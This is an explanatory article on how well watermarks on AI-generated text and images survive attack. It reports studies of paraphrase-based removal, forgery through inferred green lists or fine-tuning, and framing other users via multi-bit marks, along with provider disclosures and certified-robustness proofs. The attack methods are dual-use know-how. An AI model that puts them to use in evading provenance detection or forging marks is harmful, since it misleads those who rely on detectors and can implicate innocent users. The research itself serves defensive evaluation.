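Diaa and colleagues tested such attacks on four watermarking schemes, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The results below are for text from a 70-billion-parameter model, marked with a Gumbel-max scheme, which changes only the random draw used to pick each token.

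| Attack | No longer detected |
|---|---|
| Contractions, swapped words, synonyms | under 20% |
| Paraphrase by Llama-2-7B, untuned | 61.8% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 86.1% |
| Paraphrase by Llama-2-7B, tuned on a different scheme | 90.9–97.6% |
| Paraphrase by Qwen2.5-7B, tuned on this scheme | 97.3% |

Tuning raised Llama-2-7B's success rate from 62% to more than 90%, and a paraphraser tuned on another scheme did about as well as one tuned on the right one. In a second set of tests, on a smaller provider model, the tuned paraphrasers removed at least 96.6% of the marks when they faced the scheme they were tuned on, and at least 94.3% when they faced another. The attacker hardly needs to know which scheme the provider uses, as long as it belongs to the same broad family as the one used for tuning.

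The likely reason, according to Diaa and colleagues, is that all four schemes hide the mark in individual tokens. A paraphraser can learn to avoid repeating sequences from the original, to make the changes that reduce quality the least, and to judge how much it has to change on average. One example passage, marked with green lists, had 163 green and 36 red tokens. An ordinary paraphrase left 125 green and 69 red. The tuned paraphraser left 81 green and 78 red, about what chance would give if half the vocabulary is green.

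The attack took less than seven hours on one GPU and cost under $10. Diaa and colleagues included poor rewrites in their success rates and measured quality separately. An automatic judge gave the tuned paraphrasers an average quality score of about 0.85 and GPT-3.5 a score of 0.84. Even with these averages, some of the rewrites that escaped detection could still be bad, so the success rates are not directly comparable with results that count only good texts.

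### Removing a mark without knowing the scheme

If tuning an attack on the wrong scheme works almost as well as tuning it on the right one, an attacker might not need any special preparation. Li and colleagues tested this in *MarkSec*. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% and counted a removal only if an automatic judge rated the rewritten text at least 3 out of 5.

One study compared ordinary rewriting with five specialised attacks, each of which first extracts information about the watermark from the provider's model. It tested each attack on four versions of the green-list scheme, and the best ordinary rewriter did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The other two went to B4, an attack that trains a stand-in for the provider's model, which led by 13 percentage points in one and 3 in the other. With 100 texts per test, the 3-point lead could easily be chance, and even the 13-point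 lead is borderline.

Jovanović and colleagues' removal attack was among the five. It made the detector miss 75–88% of the marked texts, but only 41–53% of the attacked texts both escaped detection and passed the quality check, compared with 59–80% for DIPPER alone. The attack lowers text quality because it avoids green words even where they are the natural choice.

This is consistent with the 80% that Jovanović and colleagues reported for SelfHash. They chose long texts because ordinary paraphrasing already removes most marks from texts under 400 tokens, and learning the lists helps most where ordinary paraphrasing fails. Li and colleagues also did not include a paraphraser tuned on surrogate keys, which is the specialised attack with the best record.

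The results for SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's scheme, are the most relevant to watermarks now in use. Asking a language model to rewrite the passage, which requires no knowledge of the watermark, removed the mark from 178 of the 192 passages that the detector had originally caught, and 170 of the results passed the quality check. A more specialised attack, which uses the provider's own token scores to choose its edits, removed the mark from 186 of 191 passages, but only 49 of those texts passed. The quality scores came from a model rather than human readers, but the gap between 170 and 49 is too large to be explained by noise in the scores.

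A provider that keeps its scheme secret may therefore get little protection against removal. Forgery is different because a forger has to produce the provider's own pattern. In the forgery tests by Li and colleagues, the detector accepted none of the unwatermarked texts a model had written. It accepted 98–100% of the forgeries made by DE-MARK, an attack that infers the green lists from the provider's token scores, and 47–64% were accepted and also passed the quality check. Two of the four tested versions of the scheme use the last three tokens to choose the list. On those two, DE-MARK forged the watermark almost every time but never removed it.

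Jovanović and colleagues' forger, by contrast, succeeded at most 1% of the time in the same tests. The scheme was not secure, since DE-MARK forged it easily. The low rate more likely comes from a badly matched set-up, because each attack had its own budget and Li and colleagues call these runs a small feasibility check. Carmona and colleagues ran Jovanović and colleagues' forger against a similar scheme and got over 90% of its texts accepted, though at a looser false-positive rate of 5%.

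### Stable lists and changing lists

Carmona and colleagues argue that an attacker can use a watermark's published design to decide which attack to use. The attacker should learn the green list and forge the watermark if the list stays the same, but paraphrase the text if the list changes every few tokens.

They scored each watermark by whichever attack did more damage. Their attackers know the design but not the key, have watermarked text from the provider, and cannot query the detector. For forgery, they reported how often a detector with a 5% false-positive rate accepts the best forger's texts. For removal, they reported how much of its ability to tell marked from ordinary text the detector loses after the most damaging edit. They did not require the attacked text to be of good quality in either case. The first number in each cell below is for OPT-1.3B and the second is for Mistral-7B.

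| Watermark | When the key changes | Forgeries accepted | Detection ability lost | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Every token | 6% / 9% | 66% / 68% | Removal |
| Unigram | Never | 100% / 100% | 15% / 18% | Forgery |
| KeyedLex | Every sentence | 33% / 56% | 53% / 60% | Removal |

Text written without knowledge of the key has a 5% chance of passing this detector, so attempts to forge SynthID-Text's watermark succeed barely more often than chance. Paraphrasing removes most of the watermark, as the providers that use this kind of scheme acknowledge.

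KeyedLex, Carmona and colleagues' own design, is a compromise between the other two. It has four secret green lists. The software sorts each sentence into one of four groups by its mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes, and the group determines the list for the next sentence. Paraphrasing usually changes words more than grammar, so the group often stays the same. The detector also tests every sentence against all four lists, so it can find the mark even when an edit has changed the group. A forger has to learn four lists instead of one, and cannot match them to individual words as easily as when the list depends on the previous token.

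The weaker-side score corrects a fault in earlier tests. A developer who tested only forgery would have called SynthID-Text secure, and one who tested only paraphrasing would have called Unigram robust. But the score describes the worst outcome for the provider across all attackers, not the choice a particular attacker would make. A student who wants to hide the origin of an essay, for example, gains nothing from a scheme that is easy to forge. The score also compares two different quantities, as Carmona and colleagues note. Whether losing 53% of detection ability is worse than accepting 33% of forgeries depends on how much each kind of failure matters.

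KeyedLex's lead is also less certain than the table suggests. Its biggest losses came from Diaa and colleagues' tuned paraphraser, but Carmona and colleagues had tuned it on Unigram, never on KeyedLex, and used the same model against every scheme. Diaa and colleagues' results suggest that tuning on the right scheme might add only a little, but the schemes they compared all work token by token. KeyedLex depends on sentences, and a paraphraser tuned on it might learn to merge or split them. Deleting all the punctuation, which hides where sentences end, already reduced KeyedLex's detection ability by about half. The 53% and 60% figures are lower bounds, as are those for SynthID-Text, so better attacks could change the order.

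Detection ability is also a generous measure because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones with far too many false accusations. If the detector's scores for marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, the losses measured on OPT-1.3B imply that, at a 1% false-positive rate, it would catch about 4% of attacked SynthID-Text passages, 7% of KeyedLex passages and 37% of Unigram passages. KeyedLex keeps more detection ability than SynthID-Text, but a provider using either would miss more than nine in ten attacked texts. Even with Unigram, which seems to resist paraphrasing, the provider would miss nearly two thirds. Before any attack, the detector caught 87.5% of KeyedLex texts at this false-positive rate, compared with 100% for SynthID-Text.

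Someone who doesn't know a watermark's design can still forge it, but may need far more of the provider's text. A forger who knew that Unigram uses a single list counted words in 200 marked texts, and the detector accepted 89% of the forgeries on Mistral-7B. Another forger fine-tuned a copy of the model on 10,000 marked texts, which does not require knowing the scheme, and reached 100%. For KeyedLex on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning worked much better than counting words. The detector accepted 56% of the texts from the fine-tuned copy and 24% from the forger that counted words for each list.

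### Changing who gets the blame

A *multi-bit* watermark carries a message, such as the number of the account that requested the text, so that the provider can trace harmful text to a user. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *Pin It on Anyone*, showed that an attacker can change this number to one they choose without knowing the key.

The attacker has several accounts, the hidden number for each, and the unmarked model. They can also read the probability that each marked account gives to every possible next token. By comparing these probabilities with the unmarked model's, they can see which half of the vocabulary an account favours at any point in the text.

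In the simplest kind of scheme, the key determines which bit of the account number is used at each point in the text, and accounts with the same value for that bit favour the same words. Suppose account numbers have four bits and the attacker owns accounts 0000 and 1100. The two accounts favour opposite words where the first or second bit is used, and the same words where the third or fourth is used. To frame user 0011, the attacker uses the words that account 0000 favours where the two accounts differ, and the words it avoids where they agree. A paraphraser restricted to these words then rewrites the text, and the provider's decoder reads 0011.

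The attacker cannot do the same for user 1000, because its first and second bits differ and the attacker cannot tell those bits apart with only these two accounts. Batorski and colleagues prove that no attacker with these accounts could succeed more than half the time. A third account, 1010, would separate all four bits and let the attacker do the same for any user. An attacker with n accounts can separate at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ bits, so a 16-bit number requires at least five accounts, and usually more if the attacker cannot choose their numbers. Batorski and colleagues used 12 accounts.

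On MPAC, a watermark that embeds a number in the text, the decoder read the number the attacker chose in 96–100% of rewritten texts, for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers and four models. With ordinary paraphrasing, only about half the bits matched, as expected from guessing. No false-positive rate applies, because the decoder always returns some number. The attack also worked on four other schemes, to varying degrees. It needed only one account to break CycleShift but many to break RSBH. For 32-bit numbers, it needed texts longer than 200 tokens to work reliably.

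The rewriting damaged the texts, and Batorski and colleagues set no minimum quality. Two AI judges rated the texts rewritten to frame another user 2.3 to 3.2 out of 5 on average for faithfulness to the original, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for ordinary paraphrases. This would matter to a student who wants to keep an essay's meaning, but someone trying to frame another user needs only a harmful text that reads well, even if its meaning drifts from the original.

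The access the attack needs is a bigger limit. Few outsiders can see both the unmarked model and the full list of token probabilities for a commercial service, so Batorski and colleagues describe the attack on closed models as an insider threat. A provider could also hide account numbers from users, choose the favoured words differently for each account, or stop returning probabilities. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so a service that runs one with a watermark may give an attacker much of what they need.

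*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a multi-bit watermark that hides a message in the random draw, and defines two kinds of attacker. The non-adaptive attacker edits or rewrites the text without regard to how the watermark works. The adaptive attacker has read the full specification and can use public watermarked text, open models and private copies of the scheme. Neither has the key or any feedback from the detector.

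For both attackers, Guo and colleagues prove that the chance of reading a bit wrongly is at most

exp(−TΓ²/2)

where T is the number of tokens that carry evidence about the bit, and Γ is a minimum for the average strength of evidence in favour of its true value, at most 1. Against the non-adaptive attacker, edited tokens add only noise, so Γ depends on how much evidence survives and how strong it is. The adaptive attacker may also be able to make the edited tokens point towards the wrong value.

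If half the evidence survives with a strength of 0.6, Γ is 0.3 against the non-adaptive attacker, and with 100 tokens per bit the chance of an error is at most about 1%. If the adaptive attacker can give the other half a strength of −0.4, Γ falls to 0.1 and the limit rises to 61%. At −0.6, Γ is zero and the formula no longer gives a useful limit on the error.

The proof does not limit how far the adaptive attacker can push the evidence in the wrong direction, so only a test with attacks built for the scheme can show that. The proof's upper bound on the error rate is also weak for short texts. In the most demanding setting, PURA packs 36 bits and four check bits into 200 tokens, and each token carries at most three bits, so each bit gets evidence from at most 15 tokens on average. With Γ at 0.3, the upper bound is then 51%, no better than random guessing. In practice, the scheme does much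 better on unedited text, recovering all 36 bits 91.7% of the time.

Guo and colleagues describe the adaptive attacker without mentioning accounts with known numbers, which Batorski and colleagues' attacker uses to frame someone else.

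## Can a provider keep its watermarking method secret?

PURA's adaptive attacker starts by reading the full specification, so a provider might hope to stop such attackers by never publishing one. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record labels and technology companies, tried this in September 2000 while choosing technology to protect digital songs. It invited the public to break four audio watermarks and two other security technologies without explaining how any of them worked.

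### Four secret marks for music

For each watermark, SDMI released one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. Entrants had about three weeks to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound. They never had the software that added or detected the marks, but an online service checked their attempts.

A group around the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten described its entry in *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001). The researchers compared the two versions of the same song to see what the mark had changed. One mark consisted of faint echoes whose timing varied, so they searched for patents on hiding data in echoes and found one describing a similar method. They reported that the online service accepted their attacks on all four watermarks.

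SDMI offered prize money on the condition that winners keep their methods confidential, and the researchers gave up the money so they could publish. In April 2001, a recording industry executive who also acted for SDMI warned them that publication could expose them to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against breaking copy protection. They withdrew their paper from a workshop that month and in June asked a court to confirm their right to publish. The industry said it had never meant to sue, and the researchers presented the paper at a security conference in August.

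The contest helped the attackers by giving them the same song with and without the mark. Few people who want to remove a mark from a song would have such a pair. But OpenAI's text watermark, announced in October 2026, is optional for customers who use its models through the API, the interface for software developers, so they can ask a model the same questions with the watermark on and off and compare the answers.

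### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

AI providers have been more open than SDMI about how their text watermarks work. Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in October 2024, and Google released the code, including a version ready for commercial use, but not its keys or the settings it uses in the Gemini chatbot. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported that users rated marked and unmarked answers equally highly across about 20 million Gemini responses. The researchers acknowledged that the mark works best on long answers to open-ended requests.

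Anthropic did not at first say how its watermark worked. On 11 August 2026, Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* reported that new Claude models would add invisible marks that travel with copied text and survive some editing. A United Nations University page included a guess, labelled as speculation, that Claude favoured words on a green list. On 14 August, Anthropic said its method was a version of SynthID-Text, which changes the random draw that picks each word instead of favouring words on a list.

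Guessing the wrong watermarking method might not hurt an attacker much. Diaa and colleagues' paraphrasers worked almost as well against schemes they had not been tuned on, in tests that covered both green-list watermarks and watermarks placed in the random draw.

Anthropic has since said that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing can make the mark undetectable (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*, as it stood in November 2026). It also said that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not mark its text reliably if the user changes its sampling settings, so a user of that model might avoid the watermark without editing anything. Anthropic gives no detection rates or false-positive rate.

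Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, list what an auditor of Claude's watermark would still need to know:

- how strongly the watermark is applied
- whether it switches off when the model has little choice of words, and at what point
- how Anthropic manages the keys and sets the detector's threshold
- how well the mark works in different languages and kinds of text

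OpenAI built an earlier text watermark but decided not to release it. In 2024 it called bypassing that watermark "trivial", The Decoder reported. On 5 October 2026 it announced a new one, textGrain, for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, with a technical report. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

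*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes textGrain, which divides the vocabulary into groups at each step and uses the key to give the groups random scores. The system then shifts the draw towards high-scoring groups, while keeping each word's probability the same on average. An *entropy budget* limits how much of the randomness in the choice the key can remove. For example, a choice between two equally likely words has one bit of randomness. With a budget of one half, at least half a bit remains random even to someone who has the key, whereas in Gumbel-max sampling the key decides the word completely.

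OpenAI also published detection rates. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) gives the following results, all at a target false-positive rate of 1%:

| Text | Marks detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, subjects such as psychology | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, subjects such as psychology | about 95% |
| 400 tokens, separate editing test, before editing | about 92% |
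| The same test, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| The same test, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

Detection was much less reliable on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. OpenAI also said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company gave no figures for the comparison.

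Swapping in synonyms doesn't exploit how textGrain works, so the 17% is an upper limit on what the detector would catch if an informed attacker changed a quarter of the words. That is about 75 words in a 400-token passage, at roughly three words for every four tokens.

Detection rates like these can also reveal part of a design. Suppose the detector's scores for marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of equal width. A 92% detection rate then means that marked passages score about 3.7 standard deviations above unmarked ones on average. Passages with 10% and 25% of their words changed score about 2.7 and 1.4 above, so the edits destroyed about 27% and 63% of the evidence. The losses would be 10% and 25% if the evidence from each word depended on that word alone, and 27% and 58% if it also depended on the two words before. The second pair is close to the losses inferred from OpenAI's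 measurements, which suggests that textGrain combines the key with the last few tokens, as SynthID-Text does.

Publishing the method let outsiders examine it within weeks. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee calculated how much marked text must survive editing for any detector to find the watermark. For a 10,000-token text in which the model usually gives the most likely word a probability of about 90%, their formulas, ignoring constant factors, require about 10% of the marked tokens to survive with textGrain and about 3% with Gumbel-max. They showed that the entropy budget alone did not cause this weakness, since another scheme with the same budget remained detectable where textGrain did not. Their analysis covers edits made without regard to the key, so it doesn't show how textGrain would do against a tailored attack.

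They also proposed a better detector that uses the same token scores as OpenAI's. OpenAI could adopt it without changing how it marks text.

### Working out a method from its output

Even if Anthropic had never named its watermarking method, outsiders could have investigated it by querying Claude. In SynthID-Text, the key and the last four tokens determine the scores used in the tournament that chooses the next token. With 30 rounds, if two words are equally likely, the same one almost always wins whenever the four preceding tokens are the same.

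An outsider can test whether the preceding tokens fix the model's random draw by asking it 20 times to choose heads or tails, in a sentence that always begins with the same four tokens. A model equally likely to choose either would give 20 identical answers about once in 500,000 attempts. The model may be biased toward heads, so the outsider repeats the test with other openings. If the answer is always the same for one opening but differs between openings, something is fixing the draw. The outsider can then change one token at a time, moving further back, to find how many tokens affect the result.

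Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues developed tests of this sort in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024). Their tests check for three families of text watermark using ordinary queries, and can also estimate some of a scheme's settings. They found no strong evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro.

Providers can make these tests harder by varying the seed between answers, which Nemecek and colleagues say some implementations do to stop answers becoming too alike. textGrain leaves some randomness in each choice, so the 20 answers would probably not all match, and an outsider would need more queries to notice that one answer came up too often. But a provider cannot remove every regularity, because the detector needs one to find the mark.

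In April 2026 a developer claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID watermark for images, and Google denied it. To settle such a dispute, someone has to run the claimed removal method on new pictures and submit them to the real detector. They also have to report how many of the pictures the detector flagged before removal and how much the method damaged them. Finding a regular pattern in the pictures isn't enough, because the detector may rely on something else.

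This kind of test became easier the following month. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began adding SynthID to its own images in May and opened a tool that lets anyone check a picture for the mark. Developers have been able to run the checks automatically since July. A method that removed SynthID from OpenAI's pictures might still fail on Google's if the two companies use different keys or versions.

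### Private detectors and untested removal tools

Access to the text detectors is much more restricted. Anthropic's is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, independent researchers and businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. It said it limits access because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, whereas researchers usually keep detectors private because attackers could use them to guide their edits.

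A private detector makes the provider's error rates hard to check. With access to the detector, a researcher could test a claimed false-positive rate of 1% by submitting 10,000 texts written by people. About 100 flags would support the claim, and 200 would refute it. Without access, people outside the company have to trust its figure. Nemecek and colleagues point out that people whose own writing is wrongly attributed to a model can only challenge the result through the company that produced it.

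Outsiders can't check how a provider assigns its keys. Anthropic says its watermark cannot identify a user. But if a provider gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text to a customer by finding the key that matched, and the text would look the same as if everyone shared one key. According to Nemecek and colleagues, only an independent audit could settle this.

Unchecked claims about removal spread quickly in August 2026. Some Claude users complained that the watermark was useless because it was easy to remove, and others that nobody could escape it. Within a week of the announcement, more than 10,000 people had bookmarked a removal tool on GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

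A watermark-removal tool may well work. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) examined *watermarks-remover*, which cleans up unusual characters and then has a commercial language model rephrase the text. They considered the first step unnecessary and the second equivalent to their own rephrasing attack. In the *MarkSec* tests, ordinary rewriting had already removed most of SynthID-Text's marks, and anyone with access to a chatbot can do the same without a special tool.

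A developer could test a removal tool on a private copy of SynthID-Text with a surrogate key, but the results could still mislead. Nemecek and colleagues watermarked text from two open models and set the detector to a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flagged 39% of unedited 200-token passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones. A tool that returned every 200-token passage unchanged would therefore appear to remove 61% of the watermarks. A fair test has to count only passages that the detector flagged before the attack.

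The rates can't be compared directly with the 80% that OpenAI reports for textGrain at the same length, because the models and texts differed. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple detector that averages the token scores, while Google's released code includes a trained one.

The same detector did barely better than chance on computer code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so little choice in what to write. A removal tool tested on code would appear to succeed almost every time.

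### What a public detector gives away

Milis and colleagues measured how much a public detector would help attackers. They compared attackers who had no detector, a detector that returned only yes or no, or a detector that returned a score for every token. The detector's false-positive rate was 0.1%. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a Gumbel-max watermark with one key.

| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Score for every token |
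|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewriting the text | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rewriting a text | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

A yes-or-no detector mainly helps attackers by showing when they can stop editing. They can try gentle rewrites before drastic ones and keep the first version that escapes detection. This raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points here and slightly reduced the damage to the text. Scores for individual tokens help much more, because they show which words carry the watermark. A single p-value for the whole text is almost as useful, because an attacker can work out a token's score by removing the token and seeing how the p-value changes.

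Hiding the scores does not prevent forgery if anyone can query the detector without limit. With a 1% false-positive rate, a forger who writes 100 sufficiently different versions of a false statement can expect the detector to flag one by chance. The provider could lower the rate to one in a million, but the detector would then miss more marked text. If textGrain's scores follow the same bell curves, detection on unedited 400-token passages would fall from 95% to about 22%. Limiting queries would avoid this loss of detection, but a forger with many accounts could evade the limit.

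Nemecek and colleagues want detectors to report scores so that outsiders can test removal claims properly. These results complicate that request, because scores also help attackers. A provider could reasonably give the public yes-or-no answers and give scores only to approved testers.

Milis and colleagues propose a second way to allow public checks. The provider picks one of two keys at random for each token. It publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key secret. Someone who uses the public detector to forge or remove the mark changes only the public half of the evidence, so the provider can look for an imbalance between the halves.

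In a simplified version of the test, the provider counts how often a token scores higher under the public key than under the private one. For 100 tokens of untouched text, the count should be about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If a forger pushes the count to 70, it is four standard deviations above chance. The actual test also uses the size of each difference, and compares the total with what it would be if the signs were random.

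The strongest forgery attack succeeded on almost all the texts. This test caught most of those forgeries, but the provider would still accept the rest as genuine. The test also does little against ordinary rewriting, which weakens both halves of the mark. The researchers assume that the private key stays secret. Several of them work at Meta, which developed the two-key watermark they tested, so an independent attempt to defeat the scheme would be useful.

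### The case for partial secrecy

Lukas and colleagues, whose surrogate-key attack defeated five image watermarks, acknowledge that keeping a method secret can hold off adaptive attackers until it leaks. Attackers who don't know the scheme can't build a private copy to practise on, and practice made the surrogate-key attack much more effective. The delay could help a provider that needs its image watermark to work for a few months.

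Secrecy helps less for text. Paraphrasing removes many marks whether or not the attacker knows the method, and the provider has to let customers query the model, which gives outsiders material for studying the method. Anthropic kept its method undisclosed for three days, so we can infer little from its case about how long a determined provider could keep a method secret.

A provider could instead publish its method and keep the settings secret. Nemecek and colleagues argue against this too, because knowing the settings doesn't help anyone find the key, and successful removal attacks don't need them. The argument is weaker for forgery. A forger who learns the mark by counting words needs to know how many preceding tokens the mark depends on. Jovanović and colleagues' attack on SelfHash, for example, was much less effective without the counts for shorter contexts. Hiding the context length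 might therefore slow a forger down, though anyone who can query the model may be able to work it out.

The software developer Tim Bray saw less need for secrecy, writing in *Text Watermarking* (2026) that a provider only has to keep the seed of its random number generator secret. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, but a provider that gives out detailed scores can endanger the watermark even if the seed never leaks.

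## Can a mathematical guarantee replace a set of attacks?

Testing a watermark against a fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound on an attacker's success, because a better attack may exist. A proof can give an upper bound by showing that no change up to a certain size, such as 11 edited words, defeats the detector, however much the attacker knows. A watermark with such a proof has *certified robustness*. Testers no longer have to guess which attacks people will invent, but the proof is useful only if attackers have to keep their changes within that size.

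### Counting edits to a fixed green list

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, introduced Unigram, the watermark with one fixed green list, partly because they could prove how much editing it withstands. They measure editing by *edit distance*, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another.

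Take the 200-token text with 140 green tokens again, and a threshold of z = 4, which means 129 green tokens. One replacement can turn at most one green token red. Inserting a red token or deleting a green one lowers the score less, because the text's length changes too. The worst that 11 edits can do is leave 129 green tokens, so the detector still flags the text. Twelve replacements can leave 128 and defeat it. When half the vocabulary is green, the detector withstands any number of edits below

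(z − τ) × √(Tγ(1−γ))

where z is the text's score before editing, τ is the threshold and T is the number of tokens. Here that is (5.66 − 4) × 7.07, or about 11.7. The guarantee improves with length. A 2,000-token text that is also 70% green withstands any 310 edits, or 15.5% of its length instead of 5.5%.

The guarantee holds even against someone who has the green list, since Zhao and colleagues allow the attacker any information and any amount of computing. Someone who replaces words at random would need about 59 changes to avoid detection. If the list instead depends on the previous token, one replacement can turn two green tokens red, so the guarantee covers only 5 edits. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that the fixed list is twice as robust.

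Proofs can contain mistakes too. According to the formula printed in the 2023 paper, the watermark in this text should still be detectable after 18 edits, but 12 replacements are enough to defeat the detector. The derivation leaves out the factor 1/√(γ(1−γ)), which doubles the z-score when half the vocabulary is green. With the factor restored, the formula gives a limit of 9 edits, which is safe but lower than the direct count.

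The paper's guarantee against false accusations is too loose to use on short texts. Keeping the false-positive rate below 1% by the guarantee alone would require a threshold of about z = 45 for 200 tokens, even if no word appeared twice, but the highest possible score at that length is about 14. A provider would still have to set the threshold by measuring unmarked text.

Eleven edits is also far fewer than a paraphrase normally makes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase by another model can make many edits and still keep the meaning. In their test, having ChatGPT rewrite watermarked answers to questions cut detection from 100% to 44%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

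### How far a certified picture can change

The size of a change to an image is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the original and altered colour values. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved that no change below a certain size can remove or forge a mark. They allowed the attacker to know everything, including the hidden message and the decoder's parameters, which goes beyond Kerckhoffs's principle.

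The guarantee comes from *randomised smoothing*, a technique developed for classifiers. The detector makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and reads the hidden bits from every copy. It calculates the share of bits in each copy that match the provider's message, and flags the picture if the median share is at least 83%, or 25 of 30 bits. Altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the new cloud overlaps most of the old one, so most of the readings stay the same.

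Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has length R. The theorem implies that the median after the attack cannot fall below the Φ(−R/σ) percentile of the readings before it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For R = σ this is about the 16th percentile, so if at least 84% of the noisy copies match in 25 bits or more, no change of length σ can remove the mark. For R = 2σ, about 98% of the copies must match that well. The same reasoning limits how high an unmarked picture can score after a small change, which rules out forgery within the limit.

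Jiang and colleagues mostly used σ = 0.1, 10,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if every copy decoded perfectly, they could conclude only that failures are rarer than about 0.07%, which corresponds to R = 3.2σ, or 0.32. Their 128 by 128 pixel images had 49,152 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.32 spread evenly across them alters each value by less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

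Changing every value by one full step would be invisible, but the change has a length of 0.87, well outside the limit. The noise that defeated Tree-Ring altered values by up to two steps. Shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels usually produces a much longer change, because almost every pixel takes the colour of a nearby one, yet the picture looks the same.

Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues found that the guarantee got worse when σ was too small, and also when it was so large that the decoder could no longer read the message through the noise. Smoothing did help against some changes that the proof may not cover. Under JPEG compression at quality settings down to 20, the smoothed detector missed almost no watermarked pictures, while the ordinary one missed up to 25%. However, this test result doesn't guarantee that smoothing will work against other attacks.

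### Proofs that depend on hard problems

Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) compares several text watermarks of this kind. All are *undetectable*, meaning that no efficient test without the key can distinguish marked from unmarked output, however many answers the tester collects. Counting words, which reveals the green lists of other watermarks, would therefore reveal nothing about these.

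Christ, Gunn and Zamir, who introduced this definition, assume only that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, their detector works only if a long block of text survives word for word.

Christ and Gunn later used a *pseudorandom code* to make a watermark that tolerates changes throughout the text. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it from a damaged copy, but the redundancy leaves a visible pattern. In a pseudorandom code, the encoded message looks like random bits to anyone without the key. The language model uses these bits when it randomly picks words, following each bit as closely as it can without changing the words' probabilities. The detector reads the bits back from the text and checks whether they decode.

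The security of their code depends on a problem called *learning parity with noise* (LPN). Someone sees many sums of randomly chosen bits of a secret string, with some of the answers wrong, and has to work out the string. Mazor and colleagues compare what different schemes achieve:

| Scheme | Changes the proof covers | Randomness the text needs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | Any, if a long block stays unchanged | Can be below one bit per token | One-way functions exist |
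| Christ and Gunn | Random replacement of almost half the tokens | Grows with the vocabulary | LPN is very hard |
| Golowich and Moitra | Edits of the attacker's choice to almost all tokens | Grows with the vocabulary | A certain kind of pseudorandom function exists |
| Mazor and colleagues, main scheme | Random replacement of almost half the tokens | One bit at a fixed share of tokens | LPN is very hard |
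| Mazor and colleagues, extension | Edits of the attacker's choice to a small share of tokens | One bit at a fixed share of tokens, across the whole text | A newer assumption about scrambled codes |

A proof about random replacement, like a test with a fixed attack set, covers only some attacks. In the model Mazor and colleagues use, the attacker decides in advance what might replace each word, but the positions are then picked at random. Such a proof doesn't cover an informed attacker who chooses the positions, or a paraphraser that also reorders and merges sentences.

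Golowich and Moitra's guarantee is much stronger, since the attacker can choose the edits and make a great many. But it holds only if the model had many plausible choices for a large share of the tokens, and a model that has just written "Barack" has almost no choice about the next one. In any scheme that uses an error-correcting code, a token like this can produce a wrong bit before anyone edits the text, so the code can tolerate fewer errors from edits.

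A better design cannot remove the need for randomness either. Mazor and colleagues show this with a hypothetical model that writes a long series of zeros and ones, each equally likely. An attacker writes a new series by flipping a coin for each position. At least half the time, the new series differs from the watermarked one in no more than half the positions. A detector that withstood every change of that size would have to flag at least half of all random series, including those that no model wrote.

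These theorems also apply to "sufficiently long" passages, and the security they guarantee improves as the key grows. To learn what happens to a 200-token answer, a provider would still need to work through the constants or run tests.

### A detector that anyone can run

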